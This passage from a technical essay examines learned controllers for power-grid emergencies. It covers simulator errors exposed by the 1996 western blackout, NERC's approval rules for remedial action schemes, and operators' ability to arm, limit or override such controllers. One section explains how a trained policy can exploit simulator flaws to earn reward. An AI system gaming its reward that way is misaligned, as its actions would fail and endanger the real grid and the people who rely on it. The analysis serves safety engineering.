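All of these results would come from a simulator, and engineers in the western United States learned from a blackout in 1996 that theirs was badly wrong. On the hot afternoon of August 10, a line carrying 1,300 MW in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and disconnected. Five minutes later, two smaller parallel lines failed, and 13 generators at the McNary power plant began to disconnect because their protection malfunctioned. Power began to swing between north and south. The swings grew, and after little more than a minute the main lines to California disconnected. The western grid broke into four pieces, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

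Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission, then simulated the same sequence of events in the standard model of the western grid. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reports that the simulated grid survived. Its oscillations died away, its voltage did not sag, and its frequency dipped only 60 percent as far as the real grid's.

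The difference is clearest in the damping, which measures how fast oscillations shrink. A negative value means they grow. Engineers at the consulting firm Powertech Labs calculated a comfortable 8.1 percent for the standard model. Recordings from the day show damping near zero at first and −7.6 percent just before the break-up.

Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes before the model behaved like the grid:

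- They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line to Los Angeles with a detailed one.
- They added automatic generation control, which such simulations normally leave out.
- They stopped large steam plants from responding to the fall in frequency, because many real ones take minutes to do so.
- They represented how hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River actually controlled voltage.
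- They replaced a simple formula for customer demand with a mixture that included motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

The last change was needed because the simulated oscillations still died away too easily with only the other four changes. The corrected model reached −6.4 percent just before the break-up, reasonably close to the recording.

The Powertech engineers Morison, Yirga and Kundur matched the blackout with a different load model. They assumed that more of the load drew constant power however low the voltage fell, and they did not need to model motors. They concluded that adjusting the stabilising controls at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented the growing oscillations. Kosterev and colleagues thought instead that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the outage, and they objected that a model tuned to fit one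 event may not fit others.

For a learned controller, this disagreement matters more than the original error. Two models reproduced the same blackout but implied different remedies, so matching a past event does not prove a model right. A policy trained on one model might learn actions that would fail in the other, and the recordings alone could not show which policy to trust.

John Hauer of PNNL commented that a working group had reported almost all of these modelling problems years before the blackout. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the industry had approved the group's recommendations but had not carried them out.

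### How engineers check models now

After the blackout, western power plants had to undergo performance tests and update the results every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), by the US National Committee of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. Under the definitions that FERC approved in February 2026, model verification compares a model with the design and settings of the equipment, while model validation compares simulation results with measurements.

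One standard in the same order requires planners to compare their model with the grid's real behaviour at least once every 24 months, both in steady operation and during a local disturbance. Another standard requires the owners of generators and certain other equipment to supply verified and validated models. Most of its requirements take effect in April 2029, according to the list for Texas utilities in *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026).

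This is much better than what existed in 1996, but one local disturbance every two years is weak evidence about 17,205 double outages. Ordinary disturbances also rarely push voltage low enough to stall many motors, and stalled motors are the main reason for having the controller.

Engineers can test a power plant but not every air conditioner in a city, and the mix of equipment in use changes with the hour and the weather. According to slides on model validation published by NASPI (2013), an industry group for high-speed grid measurements, engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events, but the models can predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". One reason is that customers connect to individual phases of the three-phase supply. Another is that the loads' response depends on when in the voltage cycle the fault strikes, and common grid simulators average over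 the cycle.

TPL-001 requires the peak-load case to represent motors, but it accepts a single combined model of the load. That may be good enough to judge whether voltage recovers across a region, but a policy that decides every tenth of a second how much load to cut at each substation depends on finer detail.

Inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar farms, batteries and most wind farms to the grid, pose another difficulty because their behaviour during a fault depends mainly on the manufacturer's software and settings. FERC's 2026 order explains that most inverters track the grid within milliseconds and that some reduce their output or disconnect when voltage or frequency varies. FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023) had already directed NERC to close gaps in inverter data, model validation and planning studies.

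Capturing such fast behaviour can require an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model, which calculates the voltage waveform itself. The new rules require owners of inverter-based plants to supply one, but exempt older plants whose manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six grid operators, including those of Texas and New York, objected that they could not assess their grids accurately without these models. NERC replied that building one would mean deliberately stressing the plant, which could endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic models. FERC sided with NERC. This compromise is sensible for planning, but it means any training simulator will represent some equipment with generic models. EMT simulations also run far more slowly, a serious drawback for a training method that may need more than a million steps.

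### How a policy picks up a simulator's mistakes

A policy trained in simulation can learn the simulator's errors. If simulated motors recover from a fault more easily than real ones, the policy learns to wait before cutting load. On the real grid, the motors would stall while it waited, and it might then need to cut far more load.

PNNL's test showed that a learned controller can tolerate motor settings that are 10 percent off. The 1996 error was much more serious, because the standard model had the wrong sign for the damping and so showed a stable grid while the real one was breaking up.

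The algorithm can also learn to exploit a simulator error, because it keeps whatever raises the reward, whether or not it would work outside the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the settings that make solar farms disconnect when voltage is too high, cutting a large block of load at once earns a high reward, since voltage jumps back above the recovery standard and nothing bad follows. On a real grid, the same jump could disconnect the solar farms and turn a voltage problem into a power shortage. PNNL's basic reward has no penalty for high voltage, so it would not discourage this.

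An engineer who sets a relay by hand can make the same mistake, but only by accident. Training tries huge numbers of actions and selects those that score best, so it is more likely to find a flaw if one exists. Testing the finished policy in a second simulator with different load and inverter models would catch some of these cases, but it would miss any mistake that both simulators share. Marchesini and colleagues say simulators must become more realistic before methods from their benchmark could be deployed.

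### A grid that changes after training

Even an accurate simulator goes out of date. Data centres are now the clearest example, because one can draw as much power as a small city and switch to its own backup supply when voltage dips. Suppose a 300 MW data centre opens near a substation after a policy has finished training. A fault pulls the voltage down, the data centre disconnects within a fraction of a second, and the policy, which was not trained on such a load, cuts 200 MW of demand from other customers. The area has then lost 500 MW of demand, and voltage may rise too high.

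Regulators are still writing the rules for such loads. Coyne reports that in July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed rules would cover loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

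The list of studies is changing too. Texas RE (2026), which enforces the standards in Texas, reports that a successor to TPL-001 meant to account better for inverters passed its industry ballot with 88 percent approval and was due before NERC's board in October 2026. A separate new standard requires studies of extreme heat and cold at least every five years. FERC says the test conditions come from 43 years of weather records, and Coyne gives April 2030 as the deadline for the first studies. A controller for stalled air conditioners would be most useful in extreme heat, so its developers have good reason to run those cases long before then.

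### Whether fixed schemes have the same weakness

Supporters of learned control can fairly reply that fixed schemes rest on the same models. Engineers choose under-frequency thresholds in simulation, and before August 1996 operators relied on studies that overstated the western grid's stability. If a bad simulator disqualifies a learned controller, it should also cast doubt on relay settings and operating limits. For example, an inadequate model of the Los Angeles line reduced a western operating limit by 150 MW in the summer of 1997, according to Kosterev and colleagues.

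Requiring a perfect simulator would be unreasonable, since no existing scheme could meet that standard. A learned controller might even cope better with uncertainty if it trained on several competing models, such as both models of the 1996 load. Because it responds to measurements as the emergency unfolds, it can also correct for some of the model's errors.

But the reply works less well for the action itself. If real motors recover more slowly than the model predicts, a relay set to 0.85 p.u. still cuts the same block after the same delay. The engineer misjudged whether that would be enough, but still knows what the relay will do and can calculate in advance the most load it could disconnect. With a learned controller, the faulty model has also shaped when, where and how much it acts. A hard cap on the load it can cut would limit the damage from acting too much, but not from acting too late.

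A learned controller is also harder to repair. After a relay scheme performs badly, engineers can change one threshold and predict most of the consequences. Developers of a learned controller would correct the simulator and train again, which could change the policy's response to every event. The new policy might handle the event that the old one failed but fail another that the old one had handled, so planners would have to run the whole list of events again.

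## The approval rules for automatic emergency schemes

A contingency study can show that a learned controller works in a model of the grid, but the controller's owner still needs permission to switch it on. In North America, the nearest existing approval process is in NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, which is meant to prevent automatic emergency schemes from creating new risks for the grid. In *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, Henneberg and Erwin, utility engineers who helped write the standard, counted 552 such schemes in North America in about 2016, more than half of them in the west.

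PRC-012-2 took effect in January 2021. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (August 2026) lists no project to revise it. The plan includes AI tools as one focus of the next three years' work, but none of the listed projects explicitly mentions them.

### Which controllers the rules cover

NERC defines a remedial action scheme (RAS) as one that detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically takes corrective action, such as disconnecting generators or customers or reconfiguring the grid. Fourteen exclusions follow, which NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) explains one by one. Applied to learned controllers, they give roughly this result:

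| Learned controller | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A central policy that reads voltages at several substations and orders load cuts | RAS | NERC counts centrally controlled under-voltage load shedding as a RAS |
| A small policy inside each relay that uses only the local voltage | Ordinary UVLS | An exclusion covers programmes made up only of distributed relays |
| A policy that recommends actions, or carries out a sequence once an operator starts it | Operator tool | The operator makes the decision |
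| A policy that switches lines by itself to relieve an overload | Probably a RAS | It reconfigures the grid automatically |
| A policy that damps oscillations by adjusting a generator or a direct-current line | Not a RAS | The exclusions list such controls |

The PNNL controllers belong in the first row. Running one as software on a control room's existing computer would not change its class, because the definition does not depend on the hardware. It would also stay in that class if an operator armed it in advance, because it would still detect the emergency and act by itself.

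An owner would have a weak case for arguing that a neural policy is exempt from review because nobody wrote down "predetermined" conditions for it to detect. NERC explicitly includes centrally controlled under-voltage load shedding in the class of schemes that need review, and the exemption would leave the least predictable controllers unreviewed.

The second row, on ordinary under-voltage programmes, is more worrying. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-010-2* requires a study showing that the programme solves the voltage problem and works alongside generators' protection and other automatic schemes. That is reasonable for relays that fail one at a time, but if a utility installed the same trained network in fifty relays, one flaw in the training could make all fifty act wrongly in the same emergency.

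### From submission to approval

PRC-012-2 sets out a sequence of duties that lasts for the scheme's whole life.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design and studies | Owner | Before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service |
| Review them | Reliability coordinator | Four full calendar months, or an agreed schedule |
| Resolve every reliability objection | Owner | None, but the scheme stays out of service until then |
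| Re-evaluate the scheme | Planning coordinator | At least once every five full calendar years |
| Analyse each operation and each failure to operate | Owner | 120 full calendar days, or an agreed schedule |
| Submit a corrective action plan | Owner | Six full calendar months after notice of a deficiency |
| Carry out a functional test | Owner | At least once every six full calendar years, or twelve for a "limited impact" scheme |
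| Update a database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least once every twelve full calendar months |

The owner may be a transmission company, a power plant or a local distributor. Its submission must cover the events the scheme addresses, the actions it takes, the studies behind it, its equipment and communications, and its detection logic and settings. The logic of a conventional scheme might be a single rule: if lines A and B are both open and were carrying more than 500 MW, disconnect generator 2. The logic of the smaller neural network that Zhang and colleagues trained would be nearly 10,000 numbers.

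The standard does not rule out such logic, and NERC lists personal computers among the platforms that owners have used successfully. The difficulty is in the review, where the reliability coordinator must check that the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". A reviewer can check a written rule by reading it, but has to run a neural policy through many simulated events. This check therefore becomes another contingency study, subject to the same doubts about the simulator.

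NERC gave the review to the reliability coordinator partly because the coordinator is less likely than other bodies to have a stake in the scheme. The standard's guidance recommends a panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. A panel for a learned controller would also need someone who could examine how the controller was trained.

FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (Order 837, 2017) approved these rules over several objections. The Bonneville Power Administration complained that western reviews took two weeks and that a four-month review period would delay its projects. FERC kept the four-month period because it wanted one timetable for the whole continent, but noted that the parties could agree on a different one. To comply with a paperwork law, FERC also estimated that the review requirement would take each coordinator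 about 16 hours of engineering time a year. That was probably low even for conventional schemes, and a serious review of a neural policy would take far longer.

If the coordinator finds a problem, the owner may propose a different solution, but the coordinator has the final decision.

### Checks after approval

Every five years, the planning coordinator must check that the scheme still works on the current grid and does not interfere with other automatic equipment. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, wanted owners to renew each scheme at this point. FERC saw no reliability reason for that, since the evaluation already ends with the coordinator confirming the scheme, requiring changes or justifying its retirement. MISO's idea has more merit for a learned controller, because the simulator used to develop its policy goes out of date, and an approval that expired would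 require the owner to justify the policy again.

The owner must also analyse every real operation to establish whether conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had harmful side effects. "As designed" is hard to apply to a trained policy. Engineers can feed the recorded measurements into a copy of the network and confirm that it produces the same cuts, but this only shows that the computer worked properly. To judge the cuts themselves, they need a written statement, made before the event, of what the policy should do. They also need this statement when the policy does nothing, because the standard covers failures to operate "when expected" too.

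If the analysis finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a corrective action plan, which sets the timetable for the repair. Until the repair is finished, operators may have to restrict flows on the grid, which gives the owner an incentive to finish it quickly.

Engineers run functional tests to find hidden faults in the installed equipment. They feed in known conditions and check that the scheme detects them, processes them and sends the right commands in time. They may test one segment at a time. A correct operation in a real emergency also counts as a test of the segments that took part.

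A functional test of a learned controller would catch a damaged network file, a miswired sensor or a delay in the measurements, but it would cover very little of the policy's behaviour. A scheme that depends on three yes-or-no conditions has only eight possible inputs, so engineers can test them all. The 2019 PNNL controller takes 110 numbers, and even if each could have only ten values, there would be 10^110 possible inputs. For the same reason, counting a real operation as a test makes less sense for a neural policy. One correct response shows that the equipment works, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would respond to a different fault.

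### When one component fails

PRC-012-2 sets two central design tests. The first is that the grid must still meet its performance requirements if any single component of the scheme fails when the scheme has to act. NERC gives the example of a power plant that becomes unstable after a short circuit unless a scheme disconnects one of its generators. If a single broken relay could stop the scheme, one short circuit could make the plant unstable, which TPL-001 does not allow.

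Henneberg and Erwin prefer to call this immunity to single component failure, because duplicating equipment is only one way to achieve it. An owner can also arm more load for shedding than necessary. If an emergency requires a cut of 200 MW, a scheme that orders three cuts of 100 MW will still succeed when one of them fails. Other automatic equipment can also serve as a backup, as can operators in slower emergencies. A scheme that addresses only extreme events doesn't need this immunity, since TPL-001 sets no performance requirements for those events.

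NERC's list of typical components includes relays, sensors, communication systems, battery supplies, trip circuits and "logic processing devices". On a literal reading, the component in a learned controller is the computer, and the network's weights are data stored on it. Running the same network on two computers would protect against one of them crashing, but both would make the same mistake if the policy were wrong. Duplicated conventional logic has the same weakness, though a reviewer is more likely to find a bad rule by reading the logic.

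The reliability coordinator can decide what counts as a component, so it could count the whole policy as a single component and insist that the grid still meet its requirements if the policy did nothing. Under-voltage relays with longer delays could then provide the backup. But if the relays alone are good enough, the grid does not need the learned controller for reliability, and the controller's only benefit is that fewer customers lose power. The relays in the PNNL and Brookhaven experiments would also need better settings to serve as this backup.

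A PNNL-type controller feeds every sensor reading into the same network, so one bad reading can change the cuts at all three buses. A lost signal that arrives as zero could look like a voltage collapse. Under NERC's guidance, a lost or noisy communication channel should not cause a false operation.

A developer could test this by repeating the whole list of events with each of the 11 inputs stuck at its last value, and then again with each stuck at zero, which multiplies the number of simulations by 22. For the 186-line network in the previous section, that would mean about 1.5 million simulations. If each took a minute, a hundred processor cores would finish them in 11 days, and a utility could easily do this.

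### When the scheme acts by mistake

The second design test concerns inadvertent operation. If one component malfunctions and makes the scheme act when it should not, the grid must remain stable, without a cascade. Equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltage must stay within its limits during and after the disturbance. Many owners reduce the risk by voting, which requires two of three devices to agree before the scheme acts.

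An older version of the standard covered inadvertent operation in general. NERC narrowed the test to a single malfunctioning component so that designs with protections such as voting could pass. The narrower test does not cover what may be a learned controller's most likely mistake, which is to cut off customers because the pattern of voltages is unfamiliar, even though every device works and every reading is correct. Voting among three copies of the same network would not help. Voting among three separately trained networks might work better, but if they learned in the same simulator, they could share its errors.

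The coordinator can still raise the issue because its checklist also calls for the owner to identify the effects of incorrect operation, and does not limit the cause to a broken part.

According to NERC's guidance, the worst effects of a fixed scheme often occur when all its programmed actions happen at once. A learned policy has no such list, so the safest assumption for the coordinator is that it could send any command the equipment around it would carry out, including every cut it is able to make. This assumption also lets the planner study the consequences without understanding the neural network.

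It also gives the owner a reason to install a separate device that caps the total load the policy can cut. An oversized cut would then happen only if the policy and the cap both failed at once. The cap could also fail by blocking every command, so the scheme would need a backup for that case.

Studies of inadvertent operation usually assume that the event the scheme guards against has not occurred. But a neural policy may be more likely to make a mistake during a disturbance, when its readings are unusual and the grid is already weak. A planner should therefore study the policy's largest wrong action both with and without a disturbance.

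### A policy that can cut 20 percent at three buses

Suppose a policy controls three buses, each with 500 MW of load, and can cut 20 percent of a bus's original load at a time. Suppose also that the planner's studies show that every 100 MW cut raises voltage at all three buses by 0.01 p.u., that voltage starts at 1.00 p.u. and that the upper limit is 1.05. (On a real grid the effect would depend on the location and would not be so even.)

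- If the policy can cut each bus only once, its largest wrong action is 300 MW. Voltage rises to 1.03 p.u., which is within the limit.
- If it can repeat the cut every tenth of a second, as the PNNL controllers can, it could disconnect all 1,500 MW within half a second. Voltage would rise to 1.15 p.u., far above the limit, and the generators would suddenly have 1,500 MW too much power.
- The largest total cut that keeps voltage within the limit is 500 MW, so the owner could set the cap there.

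The cap must also be compatible with the other design test. Suppose a failed communication link can prevent any one of the three buses from responding. If the owner divides the 500 MW equally, each bus can cut 167 MW, and the two that still work can cover events that require cuts of up to 333 MW. To cover an event that requires 350 MW, each bus would need to be able to cut 175 MW, for a total of 525 MW, and mistakenly cutting that much would push voltage over the limit.

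More training would not remove this conflict. The owner could duplicate the link and the control circuits at each bus, so that no single failure takes a bus out of the scheme and the full 500 MW is available. Otherwise, the owner would have to choose a less demanding set of events.

A smaller cut in the wrong place might overload a line and do more harm than the largest cut. With cuts in steps of 20 percent, each of the three buses can end at one of six levels, from full load to none, which gives 216 possible outcomes (6 × 6 × 6). A planner could simulate all of them, along with the most worrying sequences of cuts, without relying on how well the policy scored in training.

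Load growth can change the result. If demand at the three buses grew by 40 percent, a single 20 percent cut at each would remove 420 MW instead of 300 MW. A cap in megawatts would not grow with demand, though it might eventually become too small for the emergency.

### Limited impact schemes

A scheme is exempt from both design tests if the reliability coordinator designates it "limited impact". The coordinator may do so if neither the scheme's inadvertent operation nor its failure to operate can cause or contribute to a cascade, an uncontrolled break-up, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations on the main transmission network. The owner may then leave up to twelve years between functional tests, and the planning coordinator must confirm every five years that the designation still holds.

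This class could suit a small learned controller. One of NERC's examples is centrally controlled under-voltage load shedding that protects a contained area against voltage collapse. The example fits a little awkwardly because the class's definition mentions voltage collapse, so much would depend on how the coordinator judged the area's importance to the rest of the grid.

The western region's older class for local schemes excluded any scheme whose failure to operate could cause the loss of 300 MW of load or more. In the example above, if voltage collapsed across all three buses because the policy did nothing, 1,500 MW would be lost, five times that limit.

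In Order 837, FERC considered whether NERC should add "limited impact" to its official glossary. Bonneville and the transmission company ITC wanted a definition. Bonneville's proposed definition included schemes that affect only a local area "defined by the RAS-entity", meaning the owner. FERC decided an entry was unnecessary because schemes vary so much in type, function and location, and only one standard uses the term. Bonneville's definition would have been clearer, but it would have let an owner define the area that its own scheme could affect.

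FERC also ruled that the limited impact designation does not relax TPL-001. The 75 MW limit on planned load shedding after certain less severe events still applies, so the 300 MW policy could not be the plan for those events even if it qualified as limited impact. Several grid operators asked FERC to confirm that planners may assume every scheme operates properly, but FERC declined to interpret TPL-001 on this question. The question matters for a learned controller because a planner who assumed that the policy would make the right cuts would not study whether it does, which is the main thing that needs study.

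The exemption gives limited relief, because the owner must first show that no inadvertent operation of the scheme, whatever its cause, could do serious damage. For a neural policy, the owner must again study the largest cut the equipment would allow. The twelve-year test interval is harder to defend, because a policy could become outdated long before its next test.

### Retraining as a change to the scheme

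A functionally modified scheme needs a new review before it enters service. Under PRC-012-2, changes to any of the following count as functional modifications:

- the conditions or contingencies that the scheme monitors;
- the actions it takes;
- its hardware, apart from like-for-like replacement;
- its logic, apart from the correction of existing errors;
- its level of redundancy.

NERC makes an exception for trigger levels. If studies show that a scheme should arm when two lines carry 450 MW instead of 500 MW, the owner can make that change without a new review, as long as nothing else changes.

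Retraining is most sensibly read as a change to the logic, which requires fresh approval. An owner could argue that new weights are merely new settings, but retraining, unlike lowering a trigger, can alter the response to every event. For the same reason, retraining does not qualify as correcting an existing error in the way that a narrow fix to a programming mistake would. The standard does not mention trained networks, so an explicit ruling from NERC would help.

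The present approval timetable would rule out PNNL's idea of retraining a controller hours before a hurricane, and even the two-week western reviews would be too slow. The standard normally limits the review of a modified scheme to the modifications, but this does little to reduce the work for a retrained network, because every weight may have changed. A controller that kept learning in service would have the most difficulty, since each update could require a new approval.

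Preparing several policies in advance is more promising. An owner could train one for normal summer conditions, another for a hurricane and a third for a major line outage, and submit all three with a written rule for switching between them. The coordinator would review each policy before anyone needed it. This would keep unreviewed policies off the grid, but it would not help with conditions nobody had anticipated.

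NERC's cyber security rules also govern changes to control systems, but they would cover less. The configuration standard now in force, CIP-010-4, requires utilities to record a baseline of each covered system's operating system or firmware, installed and custom software, open ports and patches. Utilities must authorise changes to the baseline and update the record within 30 days. A new file of weights might count as custom software, but if the program loads the file as data, a utility could claim that the baseline has not changed.

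The next version, CIP-010-5, would probably make retraining easier to approve. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), it drops the compulsory baseline and applies to changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". That would include a change to a firewall rule, but would include a change to how a policy sheds load only if the update also affected security. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the new version, which becomes mandatory in 2028, though utilities may adopt it from about the end of 2026.

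CIP-010-5 is meant to keep systems secure, so a utility could follow its cyber security procedures perfectly and still install a policy that no reliability coordinator had reviewed. The owner could prevent this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, in its submission under PRC-012-2. The coordinator would then approve one exact version of the policy, and the control computer could block any other version from loading.

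## Operator authority and override when there are only seconds to act

Approval under PRC-012-2 determines which version of a policy may run. While the policy runs, certified control room staff remain responsible for the grid, and they may see a reason to stop the policy that no reviewer anticipated. In an emergency that lasts a few seconds, they have no time to intervene, so they must exercise any control over the policy beforehand.

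### What authority the rules give operators

NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires transmission operators to keep their area reliable by acting themselves or by issuing operating instructions to others. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4) gives the same duty to reliability coordinators, whose instructions also bind transmission operators. Whoever receives an instruction must follow it at all times, unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

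In its emergency standard, EOP-011-4, NERC (2026) requires operating plans that include load shedding by hand. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) covers certification, and NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) covers training. Applied to a learned controller, the main requirements have these consequences:

| Requirement | What it demands | Consequence for a learned controller |
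|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6, R1 and R3 | Transmission operators must act, and utilities and power plants must follow their instructions | An operator can order a utility to disarm its controller |
| IRO-001-4, R1 and R2 | Reliability coordinators must act, and others must follow their instructions | The coordinator can order the same thing |
| TOP-001-6, R10 and R11 | Operators must monitor the status of remedial action schemes | The control room must know whether the controller is working |
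| TOP-001-6, R13 | Transmission operators must ensure an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes | The assessment has to account for what the controller would do |
| TOP-001-6, R16 and R17 | Operators have authority over planned outages and maintenance of control equipment | Engineers need the operator's consent before taking the controller's computer out of service |
| EOP-011-4, R1 | The emergency plan must include manual load shedding that is fast enough for the emergency | Operators need load that they can still cut after the controller has acted |
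| PER-003-2, R1 to R3 | Certified operators must staff real-time positions | The controller cannot fill an operator's position |

None of these requirements specifies who may arm or disarm an automatic scheme. An operator could instruct a controller's owner to disarm it, but that might take a phone call and several minutes. Authority over maintenance does not clearly cover this either, since disarming a working controller because the grid looks unusual is not maintenance.

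NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. If a learned controller recommended that a power plant reduce its output, the plant would therefore have no duty to comply until an operator issued the instruction.

A learned controller may cut load that operators are counting on for manual load shedding. EOP-011-4 requires plans to minimise the overlap between the circuits that operators cut by hand and those that automatic relays cut. Suppose a utility has 600 MW on its manual list, and a learned controller has just cut 250 MW of it. If the reliability coordinator then orders 400 MW of load shedding, the utility has only 350 MW left to cut. According to *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from MRO, which oversees grid reliability in the middle of the continent, utilities report the amount they actually shed so that the coordinator can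 check the total. The utility would have to leave the controller's 250 MW out of that figure, or the coordinator would overestimate the relief to the grid.

European rules are broadly similar. The EU's 2017 guideline on system operation requires transmission system operators to train and certify their real-time staff, and its emergency code of the same year lets them disconnect customers manually to stop an emergency from spreading.

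### Five ways to control an automatic scheme

A person can control an automatic scheme at different moments, and each method has a different result if the person does nothing.

- **Approval:** The scheme recommends an action and waits. Without an answer, nothing happens.
- **Veto:** The scheme announces an action and carries it out after a set delay unless the operator cancels it. Without an answer, it acts.
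- **Arming:** The operator enables the scheme in advance, for an afternoon or a season, and it then acts by itself.
- **Limits:** The operator caps how much load the scheme can cut, or excludes certain places.
- **Takeover:** The operator stops the scheme once it has begun to act and continues by hand.

The choice between approval and veto matters most when the control room is busy. If an operator with several hundred alarms on the screen overlooks the controller's message, an overloaded line stays overloaded when the controller needs approval, and a mistaken load cut goes ahead when it acts unless vetoed. A utility has to decide in advance which outcome would do more harm, and for load shedding the answer will often differ from one part of the grid to another.

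### When voltage must recover in 1.5 seconds

The recovery standard used for the PNNL controllers requires voltage to reach 0.95 p.u. within 1.5 seconds after the fault ends. US transmission control centres process substation data every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

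Suppose the operator's screen updates every four seconds. A fault can end at any point in that interval, so the chance that the next update arrives within 1.5 seconds is 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 38 percent. In the other 62 percent of cases, the deadline passes before the operator can see the voltage drop. Faster sensors would remove this delay, but the operator would still have to notice the drop, judge the proposed cut and approve it, leaving enough of the 1.5 seconds for the breakers to open and the voltage to recover.

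Giving the operator a veto doesn't help. If the controller waits ten seconds for a veto, it misses the deadline every time, and if it waits one second, no operator could respond in time. An operator who takes over from the controller will also be too late to prevent its first mistake. If the operator needs ten seconds to react, a PNNL-type controller will already have made 100 decisions.

Operators can still decide in advance when to arm the controller and what limits to place on its actions. Since stalled air conditioners cause most of these emergencies, a utility might arm its controller only on hot afternoons, say for 400 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the controller were equally likely to act by mistake in any hour, this would remove about 95 percent of the risk of a mistaken action. The real reduction would be smaller, since mistakes are probably more likely when the grid is under stress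 and the controller is armed.

An operator who has to arm the controller by hand may forget to do it. It would be safer to arm the controller automatically when demand or temperature passes a set level and let the operator disarm it. An operator who lowers the controller's cap from 500 MW to 100 MW on a hunch may also leave it unable to stop a collapse, so operators should be able to choose only settings that planners have already studied.

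### Why switching off has a cost

Disarming a controller can put the grid outside its limits. In the earlier example of a city with three lines, the N-1 criterion caps the flow at 1,000 MW. The exception for single losses allows a cut of at most 75 MW. If a learned controller could cut that much immediately after a line failed, operators could let 1,075 MW flow into the city, but disarming the controller would return the cap to 1,000 MW.

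If an operator disarms the controller at that level, the grid cannot survive the loss of a line until the flow has fallen by 75 MW. For planned maintenance, the operator should therefore reduce the flow before disarming the controller. If the controller is already disconnecting customers by mistake, the operator has to disarm it first and then reduce the flow. TOP-001-6 then requires the operator to start the plan for bringing the flow back within its limit (R14). If the limit protects a wide area from a cascade, the standard also forbids exceeding it for longer than a set time (R12).

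If disarming the controller means starting an expensive generator or cutting imports, an operator who suspects a fault may wait for clearer evidence. A utility that wants operators to use the override should state in writing that they don't need proof of a fault, and should budget for some unnecessary disarming.

### When an overload develops over 15 minutes

Operator approval is realistic for slower problems. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes how it might work at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of the German one. In their proposal, software reports the loss of a line and warns that the operator must act. The operator looks at the plans already prepared for that loss and asks for a new calculation that covers only the affected region and takes less than five minutes.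 The software then presents options with their trade-offs, and the operator picks one.

If the remaining lines could carry the overload for 15 minutes, the sequence might run as follows. (Apart from the five-minute calculation, the times are assumptions.)

| Minutes after the line fails | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The operator identifies the problem and checks the prepared plans |
| 2 to 7 | The software calculates options |
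| 7 to 10 | The operator compares them and approves one |
| 10 to 13 | Control-room and power-plant staff carry it out |

With two minutes left, an operator who dislikes every option and asks for another five-minute calculation will get the result three minutes too late. The procedure therefore needs a cutoff, here at about ten minutes, after which the operator stops looking for a better answer and uses a prepared plan. It also needs a fallback in case the operator never answers, such as a conventional scheme that sheds load at minute 14.

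### How much control is possible over each type

The controllers in earlier sections differ widely in how much a person can do once trouble has begun.

| Learned controller | Time to act | Control that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Central load shedding for voltage | Under 1.5 seconds | Arming and limits, then takeover |
| The same policy installed in separate relays | Under 1.5 seconds | Fixed limits, and arming only if the control room can reach every relay |
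| Damping of oscillations | Continuous action, with perhaps a minute before a break-up | Limits and an off switch |
| Congestion control of the *RL2Grid* type | About ten minutes | Approval or veto |
| Planning for the next day | Hours | Approval, with time to ask for alternatives |

In the western blackout of 1996, operators had little more than a minute before the grid broke up. In that time, an operator might recognise growing oscillations and switch off a damping controller that was making them worse, but could not approve its individual adjustments.

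Congestion control is slow enough for an operator to approve each action, but the number of requests could make approval meaningless. At one decision every five minutes, an operator on a 12-hour shift would receive 144 requests, most of them when the grid was in no danger. After a few quiet shifts, the operator would approve them out of habit. The *RL2Grid* rule of doing nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity would remove most of these requests and leave the ones that need thought.

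### The case for giving operators the final input

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations says the operator should have the final input. It also warns that operators may accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, known as automation bias, and may lose awareness of what the grid is doing.

Other industry documents also tend to favor keeping human operators in charge. Choi and colleagues consider human oversight crucial if generative AI enters control rooms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that give operators information and recommendations in critical moments so that they can decide faster. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, carried out in late 2022 and early 2023. The working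 group behind it chose five uses to examine in detail, none of which is an automatic emergency controller: renewable energy forecasting, grid stability assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management.

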